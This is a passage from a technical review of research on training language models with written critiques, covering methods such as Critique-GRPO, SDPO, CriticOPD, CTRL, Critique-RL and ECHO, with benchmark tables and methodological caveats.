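A developer with a strong critic could also have it perform the tasks and train the learner to copy it. On τ², this worked better than critiques for the two small Gemma learners. Gemma 4 E2B scored 50.4% with copying and 46.6% with critiques and corrections, and Gemma 4 E4B scored 53.8% and 52.1%. Nemotron did better with critiques, scoring 60.3% compared with 53.3%. An equal mixture of both kinds of data was best for the two Gemma learners, which scored 53.7% and 60.1%, but Nemotron scored 56.0% with the mixture, lower than with critiques.

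On WebShop, the three learners did worse after being trained to copy the critic. They completed between 15% and 19% of the tasks, while the critic completed 53%. They tended to keep searching until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the learners had picked up how the critic explores but not when it stops. Critiques of the learner's own attempts avoid this problem because they address situations the learner gets into.

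In a small follow-up, Zeng and colleagues trained Nemotron with reinforcement learning on τ² from three starting points: the original model, a version trained on critiques and corrections, and a version trained to copy the critic. The version trained on critiques and corrections did about five points better on new tasks than the other two. The version trained to copy the critic earned more reward than the original model on the training tasks, but not on new ones. Zeng and colleagues suspect that it had learned patterns specific to the training tasks.

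Zeng and colleagues also checked whether training had removed the mistakes the critic flagged. During testing, the critic replaced any action by the smaller learners that it flagged as wrong. It intervened less often after training in every setting. On WebShop, its interventions for Nemotron fell from 6.0 to 2.7 per task. But with the critic intervening, the trained learners completed 68–75% of the WebShop tasks, compared with 80–81% for the untrained ones. The researchers take this to mean that the learners had stopped making many of the errors the critic could catch, and that the errors it missed had become more damaging.

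## Reinforcement learning experiments with critiques of the learner's own attempts

Fine-tuning uses attempts the learner made before training began, whereas reinforcement learning samples new ones throughout, so a critic can comment on the learner's current mistakes. The learner reads the critique and tries again, and both attempts receive a reward.

The simplest way to train on such an exchange is to treat it as one long task and maximize the total reward of the two attempts. Song and colleagues point out that a learner can raise this total just by getting better at following critiques, without improving its first answers, which are normally the only ones users see.

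In these experiments, learning to revise answers did not reliably improve first answers. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, a learner trained on single attempts with GRPO got 37.3% of first answers right, while one trained on two-attempt exchanges, with critiques in between, got 35.2%. On a shortest-path puzzle, the two scored within a tenth of a point of each other. The one large exception was a puzzle called Binary Matrix, where training on two attempts raised first-answer accuracy from 12.5% to 95.0%.

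### Training the first answer on the revision

Song and colleagues' first solution is to use the revision as training data for the original query. Let x be the query and x′ the longer prompt that also contains the first attempt and its critique. The learner samples a revision y given x′, and training should make good revisions more likely given x alone.

Because the revisions come from the wrong distribution, an exact method has to weight each of them by π(y | x) / π(y | x′), the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. The average of weight times reward is then

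Σ π(y | x′) × [π(y | x) / π(y | x′)] × R(y) = Σ π(y | x) R(y),

which is the expected reward of a first answer, exactly what the training is meant to raise.

The trouble is that the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If every token of a 200-token revision is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Nearly all revisions would count for nothing, and now and then one with a large weight would dominate the update. Song and colleagues found training unstable with these weights, even when they capped them, so they leave the weights out. This makes the estimate biased but much less noisy. The update becomes

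advantage of the revision × gradient of log π(y | x).

The remaining choice is the baseline, which is subtracted from the reward to get the advantage. Suppose the learner tries the shirt problem four times and gets it right once, and that after critiques all four revisions are correct. GRPO's usual baseline would be the mean reward of the revisions, which is 1, so each revision would get an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0. The learner would learn nothing from four correct solutions to a problem it usually gets wrong, and this happens more often as the critic improves.

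Song and colleagues instead subtract the mean reward of the first attempts, which is 0.25 here, so each revision gets an advantage of 0.75. The advantage of a correct revision shrinks as the first attempts improve, and it reaches zero only when the learner no longer needs the critique.

If the learner never solves a query at the first attempt, the baseline is 0, so correct revisions get an advantage of 1 and wrong ones get 0. This amounts to fine-tuning on the correct revisions. Song and colleagues also tried plain fine-tuning on correct revisions for every query, and it did worse. The difference presumably comes from queries that the learner sometimes solves, where their method also lowers the probability of wrong revisions.

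### Predicting the critique

The second solution is feedback modeling, in which the learner trains to write the critique itself. It keeps the reward on both attempts and adds a penalty:

objective = total reward − λ × critique loss.

The critique loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the critique's tokens. It treats the attempt as fixed text, so the learner gains nothing by writing attempts whose critiques are easy to predict. The formula doesn't guarantee that predicting critiques better will improve first answers. The reason to expect an improvement is the earlier argument that training on critiques changes parts of the model that a rare reward hardly changes.

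A learner that can predict critiques can also criticize and revise its own answers when no critic is available. In tests of up to five rounds of self-revision, the answers improved for a few rounds and then the gains levelled off. The results below don't include self-revision.

### A small learner and a very large critic

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the critic was Qwen3-235B, which has almost thirty times as many parameters. In most runs, the exchange ended if the learner's first attempt was correct, so the critic responded only to incorrect attempts. The table gives the percentage of first answers that were correct, with the set of mathematics problems used for training in brackets.

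| Test | Untrained | Reward only, one attempt | Reward only, two attempts | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

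The gains are enormous on the puzzles but only a few points on mathematics. Song and colleagues think this is because the training puzzles closely resemble the test puzzles. Their examples suggest another reason. A model trained only on rewards can get stuck repeating one mistake, such as declaring every problem infeasible, and a one-sentence critique is enough to correct it. Mistakes in competition mathematics are more varied, so a critique of one is less likely to apply to the next.

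To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct. The learner still got a second attempt and knew whether its first had failed. Training on revisions worked clearly better with the full critiques on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. In plain two-attempt training on Knights and Knaves, the full critiques made little difference to first answers, which is expected if such training hardly changes first answers anyway. Song and colleagues did not run this control for critique prediction, the more successful method on puzzles and mathematics.

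This is good evidence that the learner used the content of the critiques, but weaker evidence that it used the explanations themselves, since a critic this strong can include much of the solution in its comments. The main comparison here has no learner trained to imitate Qwen3-235B, the kind of control that Sharma and colleagues used, so it doesn't show whether critiques would work better than simple imitation.

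Song and colleagues also tested creative writing, where no verifier exists. On LitBench, a set of story-writing prompts with the stories scored from 1 to 10, reward-only training reached 6.83, training on revisions 8.80 and critique prediction 8.40. A method that rewrites text by comparing versions, without changing the model's weights, reached 8.25. On WritingBench, which also includes other kinds of writing, reward-only training scored 5.92 and the two critique methods 6.71 and 6.39. Language models gave all of these scores (GPT-4.1-mini for WritingBench), so it is unknown whether people would also enjoy the higher-rated stories more.

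### Adding revisions to the group

GRPO provides no learning signal on a query when every attempt fails. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, address this with Critique-GRPO, in which the learner revises its attempts only when none is correct. The method then adds a few of the revisions to the original group, choosing correct ones first. If four attempts fail and one correct revision is added, the mean reward is 0.2, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.8 and each failed attempt gets −0.2.

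As in Song and colleagues' method, the learner trains on the revision as an answer to the query alone. Without the critique, the learner would rarely have written many of the revision's tokens. Critique-GRPO gives each token of a revision the weight p / (p + γ), where p is the token's current probability without the critique. The update to a token is then proportional to γp / (p + γ)². With γ = 0.1, tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9 get almost equal updates, about 0.08 and 0.09. If the weight were simply p, the likelier token would get an update ninety times as large, and training would mostly reinforce tokens the learner already tends to write.

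The experiments compare the three types of critique described earlier. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Improved version of GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Revisions after "incorrect" | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Revisions after "incorrect" and the answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
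| Revisions after a step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Training with revisions made after a bare "incorrect" scored 1.6 to 2.0 points higher than the better version of GRPO. Step-by-step critiques added another 2.2 to 2.5 points. About half of the method's advantage therefore came from revisions made without an explanation of the error.

The averages are also less reliable than they look. For Qwen2.5-7B, the full method beat the improved GRPO by an average of 4.4 points, but 3.7 of those points come from two small competition tests. These are AIME24, which has 30 questions, and AMC23, where scores move in steps of 2.5 points. On the other six tests, the difference averages about one point.

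The critiques improved the learner's first answers by only a couple of points, but they had a much bigger effect on its revisions. Zhang and colleagues took the 29% of training questions that a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B got wrong in all four attempts and had the model revise its answers. It solved 7% of these questions when told only that its answer was wrong, and 55% when given a step-by-step critique. Giving it the right answer also led to only 7%, which is odd, since it could have copied the answer.

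Another experiment added the parts of the method to GRPO one at a time. Removing a penalty that keeps the learner close to its starting point gained 1.5 points, adding one randomly chosen revision gained 0.6, choosing better revisions gained 0.7, and adding the special token weights gained 3.1. How the learner trains on a revision therefore seems to matter at least as much as having one, although the weights act on revisions and would have no effect without the critiques.

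The critic's strength, however, hardly mattered. Qwen2.5-7B reached 47.1% with GPT-4o as critic and 48.0% with a specialized 7-billion-parameter critic. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% with its own critiques, about the same as with the step-by-step critiques in the table. This is some evidence against the idea that a self-written critique is circular, although an 8-billion-parameter model may simply be able to check a worked solution now.

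Other groups have reported weaker results with Critique-GRPO. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with both methods, and it averaged 57.0% on three mathematics tests with Critique-GRPO and 57.2% with GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter learner, Critique-GRPO was 0.9 points ahead. Those runs used a comment that relied on the reference answer instead of the full step-by-step critique. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a worse result with a Qwen3-1.7B learner, which scored 34.1% before any training, 45.4% after GRPO and 31.9% after Critique-GRPO. Both groups were proposing a rival method and had little reason to tune this one, so the failures may reflect its sensitivity to settings more than a problem with critiques. They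 still make it hard to accept the original gains as reported.

### Learning from several failures at once

Two wrong attempts can be more useful together than separately because a reader can rule out both mistakes. In the shirt problem, for example, one answer might add 20% and another might take the discount off a second time. Huang and colleagues apply this idea by giving the learner all its failed attempts at a query, each with its critique, in a single prompt. The learner then writes a new set of revisions. If every original attempt failed, one correct revision replaces a randomly chosen failed attempt. The learner also trains on revising as a separate task, so that its revisions improve over time.

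The experiments tested the method on open-ended requests. Qwen3-235B supplied both critiques and rewards, and GPT-4o judged the trained learners. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.0 on five benchmarks before training and 67.0 after GRPO with the same kind of reward. Critique-GRPO, which adds critiques of single attempts, also reached 67.0, so those critiques did not raise the average above what the reward alone achieved. Group-level feedback reached 69.3.

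The reported lead over Critique-GRPO is much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, at 9.3 points. Much of that lead comes from one benchmark score of 69.67. This score is hard to reconcile with the 12.7% improvement given in the paper's text for the same benchmark, so the Qwen figures are safer to rely on.

Huang and colleagues also removed each kind of feedback in turn and measured the relative drop in the average score.

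| Removed from the prompt | Open-ended requests | Mathematics | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques | 18.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| The other failed attempts | 12.2% | 6.6% | 2.0% |

A language model wrote critiques freely only for the open-ended requests. In mathematics, the comments drew on the reference answer, and in instruction-following, they restated a program's checks as sentences about which instructions the response broke. Model-written critiques therefore seem to help most where no verifier exists, although GPT-4o's judgments are the only measure of success there.

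*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to online shopping. The learner recommends a product, and a simulated customer rates it and writes a review. The learner then recommends again, and both recommendations go into one group for GRPO. The paper reports more accurate recommendations on three sets of Amazon reviews.

### Feedback on individual tokens

A revision costs an extra round of generation, and its reward still applies to the whole text. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, skip the revision. Their method, SDPO, is a form of the self-distillation described earlier. Minimizing the reverse KL between the learner's probabilities without and with the feedback is equivalent to giving each possible next token the advantage

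log [ π(token | query, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token | query, earlier tokens) ].

Suppose the learner wrote "40 × 1.2" and gave the token "1.2" a probability of 0.6. If that probability falls to 0.1 after the model reads the feedback, the token's advantage is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. If the probability of "40" stays the same, its advantage is 0. GRPO would have given both tokens the same advantage.

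On 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version that averages SDPO's token advantages into one number per program, which discards the information about where the mistake is. This version still beat GRPO, but by a smaller margin. So the learner gained both from the feedback's content and from having it applied to the right tokens.

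This experiment used two kinds of feedback, neither of which was a critique. One was the error message from running the program, for example that line 73 divides by zero, together with the input that caused the error. The other was correct programs that the learner had written in other attempts at the same problem. The standard prompt shows the error message only if no attempt succeeded. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the learner's own solutions alone and 48.3% with both. On science questions and tool use, where there were no error messages, training with the learner's own solutions reached 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

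SDPO depends on a model that can interpret feedback, and its advantage over GRPO grew with the size of the learner. It did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which fits the results for the smallest models in *Mind the Gap*. SDPO also needs a stable teacher. When the teacher was the current learner with feedback added, the best accuracy was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. A teacher frozen at the start of training reached 48.8%, and one that was a running average of the learner reached 49.3%.

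In Huang and colleagues' comparison on the same benchmark, SDPO scored 47.5%, group-level feedback 47.7% and GRPO 44.1%. SDPO led GRPO by 3.4 points instead of 7.6, mostly because this version of GRPO did better.

Text2Grad, a 2025 method, provides similarly detailed feedback by turning a written critique into rewards for the specific spans of text it discusses. A criticism of the "1.2" would lower that span's reward without changing the rewards for the rest of the calculation. Song and colleagues object that this still reduces the text to numbers. A span reward penalizes "1.2" without conveying that the discount applies to the original price, so the learner has to find the right calculation by trial and error.

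### Rewriting from the last error

Distillation from a stronger teacher also gives feedback on every token, but the teacher often fails to recover when it continues a learner's wrong attempt, a weakness that critiques may be able to repair. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* measures this by having a Qwen3-4B teacher take over wrong solutions by a Qwen3-1.7B learner at eight different points. On problems the teacher usually solved by itself, it succeeded 82% of the time from scratch but only 29% of the time from near the end of the learner's solution. Half of its failures at that late point ended in the learner's wrong answer. The teacher's success rate showed no such decline when it continued correct solutions, so the length of the attempt does not explain the drop.

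A teacher that has begun to treat $48 as the shirt's price gives bad guidance on the next token, but it can still identify errors when asked to list them. A separate model with the reference answer judged 73–81% of the listed errors to be correctly identified, and this share was nearly the same whether or not the teacher could still solve the problem from that point. The figures don't account for errors the teacher missed.

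The proposed method, CriticOPD, uses the teacher as the critic. The teacher is given the reference answer and writes a critique that quotes each wrong sentence and gives an instruction for what to do instead. The learner keeps its solution up to the end of the paragraph with the last error, then rewrites the rest using the critique. In the shirt example, it would keep "40 × 1.2 = 48" and continue from there to $50. The teacher scores the new part with the critique in its prompt, and the learner trains on those scores without the critique in its own prompt.

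The 1.7-billion-parameter learner averaged 50.1% over six mathematics benchmarks and three runs after ordinary on-policy distillation, and 54.7% after CriticOPD. A 0.6-billion-parameter learner averaged 34.8% and 38.9%, respectively.

The controls vary what the learner reads before it rewrites its solution. Each control was run only once, and differences of about half a point are within the usual variation between runs.

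| What the learner reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.6% |
| Critique only | 53.7% |
| A fixed notice that the solution contains errors | 53.1% |
| Correct answer only | 48.7% |

With the answer alone, the learner did worse than with ordinary distillation. According to the paper, the learner jumps to the given answer without correcting the reasoning, and so practises stating answers it hasn't derived. Adding the answer to a critique improved the score by less than a point. Privileged information therefore doesn't always inflate the apparent value of a critique.

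The fixed notice is the more awkward result because it names no mistake and suggests no correction, yet it came within 0.6 points of the critique without the answer. The critic had still chosen where to break off the solution, so the learner that read the notice knew there was an error just before that point or earlier. This fits Xu and colleagues' theory, which predicts that most of the value of feedback comes from locating the error. Rewriting from a randomly chosen paragraph would test that explanation directly.

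The critique also affected the teacher's scoring. When the learner read the critique but the teacher scored the new text without it, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.5%. Researchers separately compared the teacher's scores for a continuation that corrected the error and one that continued without correcting it. The teacher's scoring favoured the correction by 0.24 per token without the critique and by 1.47 with it.

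On new problems, the learners trained with and without critiques scored within 1.5 points of each other when they started from scratch. When they continued from wrong solutions, the learner trained with critiques scored 2.3 points higher on average, and about 4 points higher near the end. Much of what it learned seems to be how to notice and repair a mistake partway through an answer. This still improves the first answer, since the repair happens before the user sees anything.

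### How much of the gain comes from the explanation

The next table compares the methods other than Text2Grad. Gains are in percentage points, except for the open-ended benchmarks, which use their own scale.

| Method | Who gives the feedback | What the critic knows | Control | Gain over training without critiques | Gain over the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on revisions | Qwen3-235B | the query and the attempt, as the method defines it | "correct" or "incorrect" | 2.2 on MATH500 (DAPO), 42.9 on Knights and Knaves | clear on both, shown only as curves |
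| Critique-GRPO | GPT-4o and others | the query and the attempt, as the method defines it | "incorrect" | 3.8 to 4.4 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Group-level feedback, open-ended requests | Qwen3-235B | also a GPT-4o answer, for the reward | failed attempts without critiques | 2.3 (Qwen3-8B) | large, given only as a relative drop |
| SDPO | test results and the learner's own solutions | which tests failed | own solutions only | 7.6 | 5.7 |
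| CriticOPD | the teacher, Qwen3-4B | the correct answer | a fixed notice of errors | 4.6 | 1.5, or 0.6 without the answer |

The fifth column measures the effect of the whole method, including the second attempt, the extra computation and any knowledge from a stronger model. The last column is closer to the effect of the explanation itself. In mathematics, where the reported figures allow the comparison, its values range from half a point to two and a half points. For SDPO, the last column measures the value of error messages, which no model wrote.

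Most of these experiments also protect the learner from a bad critic. If a critique of the $48 answer recommends taking off another 20% and the learner writes $32, the verifier rejects that revision, and Critique-GRPO prefers any correct one. Training on revisions gives a wrong revision an advantage of zero or less. Critique prediction lacks this filter because the learner trains to reproduce the critique even if it is false. In group-level training on open-ended requests, the same model writes the critiques and awards the rewards, so if it is wrong about what makes a response good, a revision that follows its mistaken idea will probably score well.

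## Experiments that train the critic by the learner's improvement

Most of these reinforcement learning experiments used an existing model as the critic and did not train it further. Training the critic too requires a way to tell good critiques from bad ones. CriticGPT learned from contractors' rankings of critiques. Several later studies instead count a critique as good if it leads to a better revision, so the critic can learn from whatever already scores the answers.

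Let y be the first response, y′ the revision written after reading a critique, and R the score. The critic's reward can be the score of the revision,

reward = R(y′),

or its gain over the first response,

reward = R(y′) − R(y).

Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the $48 answer, and the revisions come out as $50, $48, $32 and $50. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1 under either formula, because the first response scored 0. If the first response was correct, a critique that results in a correct revision earns 1 under the first formula and 0 under the second, while one that results in an incorrect revision earns 0 under the first and −1 under the second. This difference cancels out when training compares only critiques of the same response, as GRPO does, because R(y) is the same for all of them.

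Both rewards are noisy. A sound critique gets no reward if the answering model makes a mistake when revising, and a useless one gets full reward if the model finds $50 by itself. A critique that only states the answer also gets as much reward as one that explains the error.

### A critic for code, with unit tests as the judge

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* describes *CTRL*, a method that uses the score of the revised program as the critic's reward. The critic and the model that writes the programs both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the critic's weights changed. In the first stage, the critic wrote critiques after seeing the test results and was then trained to write them without the results. In the second stage, it wrote several critiques of each program, and each critique earned a reward of 1 if the resulting revision passed all the unit tests. The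 training used 18,820 competition problems and no human labels.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, after one round of critique and revision. Figures are percentages of all the problems.

| Critic | Solved | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After the first stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
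| After both stages | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Untrained, with test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

Only 7.88% of the programs were correct at the start, so 0.85% means that the fully trained critic led the model to break about one correct program in nine. The critic trained only in the first stage led it to break more than one in three. Almost two-thirds of the improvement from the second stage came from breaking fewer correct programs. The fully trained critic also did as well as an untrained critic that could see the test results.

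After five rounds, the model solved 16.24% of the problems, about twice as many as without a critic. The gains from one round were smaller on two easier benchmarks, at 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.0 on MBPP+. When the stronger GPT-4o wrote the programs, the trained critic raised its success rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%. On LiveCodeBench, however, the untrained critic helped more, raising GPT-4o's success rate from 32.3% to 35.4%, compared with 33.4% for the trained critic. The evidence that this training helps a weaker critic guide a stronger model therefore comes mostly from CodeContests.

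### Revisions judged by another model

Many tasks have no unit tests. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, use a judge model instead (they are not the group that developed Critic-RM). Their method, refinement-oriented critique optimization, covers dialogue, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code. For each critique, the answering model writes five revisions, and Qwen2.5-72B compares each with the first response in both orders. The critic's reward is

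critique utility = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons.

Six wins, two ties and two losses give a utility of 0.7. Ideally, training multiplies each critique's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(utility / β), where β limits how far the critic moves from its starting point. With β = 0.1, the factor for a critique with a utility of 0.8 would be e², or about 7.4, times the factor for one with a utility of 0.6.

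As a control, Yu and colleagues had the same judge compare the critiques themselves and trained a second critic on those preferences. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first answers were right 42.1% of the time and answers revised without a critique 54.4%. With critiques from Llama-3-8B, revised answers were right 58.1% of the time before the critic was trained, 60.8% after the control training and 71.0% after training on utility.

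People also compared the critiques and revisions for 200 responses. They preferred the new critic's critiques to the control's by 38% to 29.5%, with the rest tied, and its revisions by 47.5% to 27%. Against a much larger untrained Llama model, the new critic's lead was far wider on critiques (66% to 15.5%) but no wider on revisions (43% to 23.5%). How much people like a critique evidently does not reliably predict how much it helps, which is a reason to doubt training on rankings alone.

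The human comparisons support the method least in dialogue, where it is most needed. People preferred its revisions to the control's by the largest margin in code, 67.5% to 15%, and by a large margin in mathematics, but programs or reference answers could have done the judging in both areas. In dialogue, people slightly preferred the control's revisions, by 42.5% to 35%. Each task had only 40 responses, so the dialogue result could easily be chance.

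### Cautious and aggressive critics

A critic has to judge whether a response needs changing and suggest how to change it. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that rewards based only on revisions train the critic's judgment poorly. They tried the two rewards above and a third that gives 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a correct one and 0 for ending with a wrong one.

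With the first two, the critic became cautious, turning fewer correct answers into wrong ones but leaving many wrong answers uncorrected. With the third, it became aggressive, correcting more wrong answers but still turning correct ones into wrong ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of first answers are correct. When the critic objects, the answering model fixes 25% of its wrong answers and spoils 20% of its correct ones, and when the critic approves, it changes nothing. The average rewards are then:

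| Critic's behaviour | Score of the revision | Extra reward for corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Objects to everything | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Always judges correctly | 0.70 | 0.22 |

A critic that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones scores slightly better under the first reward by approving everything, and much better under the second by objecting to everything. Perfect judgement would score higher under both rewards, but only 0.02 higher than constant objection under the second, so the second reward does little to train the critic to judge correctly.

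Xi and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the response matches the verifier's and 0 otherwise, and nobody revises anything. In the second, the reward is

R(y′) + weight × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0),

with a penalty for moving far from the first-stage critic. The table gives the accuracy of revised answers on three mathematics tests, with Qwen2.5-7B as both the critic and the answering model. The figures in brackets show how often the critic's verdict was correct.

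| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| Trained by CTRL's method | 53.9 (71.4) | 81.4 (83.4) | 65.0 (71.7) |
| Trained in two stages | 58.4 (85.2) | 87.7 (90.4) | 65.8 (78.1) |

The two-stage critic raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points over no critic and 3.9 points over CTRL's method. These are the best results from each training run, so they may be slightly inflated.

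More accurate verdicts alone did not improve the revised answers. In a 3-billion-parameter version, the critic judged 78.7% of MATH answers correctly after the first stage, compared with 69.3% for CTRL's method, but revised answers were no more accurate (45.9% and 46.1%). Adding the second stage raised the accuracy of revised answers to 48.6%. Using the combined reward without the first stage gave 47.6%, so most of the benefit did not require a separate stage for verdicts.

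Xi and colleagues also trained a critic for news summaries, using a reward model in place of the verifier. Revised summaries scored 20.8 with the trained critic and 19.9 with an untrained one. These scores came from the same reward model used to train the critic, so they don't show that readers would prefer the summaries revised with its help.

### How much the advice adds to the verdict

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards the critic for both its verdict and its advice. The critic receives 1 for a correct verdict. If it rejects a wrong answer, it also receives λ times the share of eight revisions that are correct. With λ = 1, a critic that rejects the $48 answer and leads to six correct revisions receives 1.75. A critic that rejects a correct answer receives 0, regardless of the revisions. The answering model revises only the answers that the critic rejects, so an accurate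 verdict also keeps correct answers from being revised at test time.

Before using reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-14B critic on about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts. On AIME25, a mathematics competition, this raised the critic's verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the accuracy of revised answers only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through weak reasoning and gave vague advice. After reinforcement learning with both rewards, the accuracy of revised answers reached 21.2%.

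A control suggests that most of the gain did not come from the reward for advice. The full method trained the critic for 600 steps on verdicts alone and then for 300 steps on both rewards. When Tang and colleagues continued with verdicts alone instead, 19.6% of revised answers on AIME25 were correct, so the reward for advice added 1.6 points. It added 1.3 and 2.1 points on two other mathematics tests.

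With a stronger base model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the last 300 steps changed accuracy by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points on the three tests. Rewarding correct verdicts alone produced most of the improvement with both models. This may be because the reward taught the Qwen critic to check answers more thoroughly, since its critiques grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens during reinforcement learning.

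Tang and colleagues filtered leaked solutions out of the critiques used for fine-tuning, but the formula for reinforcement learning has no such check. Leaked solutions may therefore account for some of the gain.

### A better revision without a better learner

These four studies trained the critic but kept the answering model's weights fixed, so the answering model was not a learner in the usual sense. Its answers improved only when it received critiques. CTRL's doubled success rate on CodeContests is therefore evidence that a critic can help at test time, but not that critiques taught the model to program.

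Xi and colleagues compared training the critic with training the answering model, using Qwen2.5-7B on MATH:

| What the researchers trained | How the model answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, beyond initial fine-tuning | one answer | 45.7% |
| The answering model | one answer | 49.8% |
| The answering model | majority vote of three answers | 52.4% |
| The answering model, to correct itself | an answer and a revision | 56.5% |
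| The critic | an answer, a critique and a revision | 58.4% |

The vote is a useful control because it also has the model write three texts per question, and the trained critic still did 6.0 points better. A developer who can run a critique for every question may therefore benefit from training the critic. But only the trained answering models improve without outside help, and self-correction came within two points of the critic. The comparison does not include a model trained on the critic's revisions, which would show how much of the benefit the answering model could learn.

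A trained critic can work with several answering models, though it helps strong ones less. The 7-billion-parameter critic raised the accuracy of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B from 79.1% to 80.3% on a 500-question version of MATH.

### Critics that train alongside the learner

If the learner's weights do change, a critic trained on its early errors may become less useful. For example, an agent learning to shop online might at first misuse the search page and later choose products that miss one requirement. By then, advice about searching no longer helps. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call such a critic stale in *No More Stale Feedback*.

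To check whether errors shift during training, researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose a learner's failed attempts from the early, middle and late stages. The common diagnoses changed in all four environments, although some errors persisted throughout in the two most complex ones.

Their method, ECHO, updates both models together. The learner attempts a task and receives a score from 0 to 1. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the learner tries again with each critique in its prompt. The learner trains on the scores of the new attempts, and the critic on their gain, measured as

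reward = log[ (1.1 − old score) / (1.1 − new score) ].

This gives more credit for improvements near the top of the scale. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. Simply subtracting the old score from the new one would give both improvements the same credit, although the last errors are usually harder to find.

The environments were WebShop, household tasks in ALFWorld, science experiments in SciWorld and web research in DeepSearch. The learner and critic both started as Qwen3-4B.

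| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
| ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

Updating the critic instead of freezing it raised the average score by 8.3 points, and by 6.0 points in a second experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. With a frozen critic, both learners averaged about a point below plain GRPO, mainly because of SciWorld, where Li and colleagues suspect that the learner followed outdated advice.

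The comparison doesn't isolate staleness, however. The method has no separate stage that trains the critic first, so the frozen critic had not been trained as a critic and may have given poor advice from the start. A fairer test would train a critic on the early learner, freeze it, and see whether its advice becomes less useful. The WebShop training curves give some support to staleness as an explanation, since the learner with the frozen critic did well early on and then slowed down.

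The co-evolving critic was still useful late in training. A second attempt with a critique scored 7.5 points higher than the first on WebShop and 3.8 points higher on SciWorld, while second attempts without a critique gained only 0.2 and 0.3 points. The critiques also became more specific. On WebShop, the share that pointed to a precise error rose from 13% to 42%, according to Gemini.

*ExecuCritic* (2026) applies the same idea to code, training a critic on the programmer model's changing output. The critic and programmer are small sets of weights added to one shared, frozen model, so the second model takes little extra memory. Joint training also means that an error in the shared reward can misdirect both models at once.

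ECHO does update the learner, but its scores may still reflect help from critiques at test time. Li and colleagues do not say whether the tested learner had critiques to read. It trained only on second attempts, with a critique in the prompt, and Song and colleagues found that practice at revising often does little to improve first answers. ECHO's lead over GRPO was 7.7 points on WebShop and 3.7 on SciWorld, almost exactly what a late critique added to a first attempt. That may be a coincidence, but if the learner did have critiques during the tests, its first attempts without them might be no better than those of a learner trained with GRPO alone.

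## Measurements of wrong critiques and their effect on the learner

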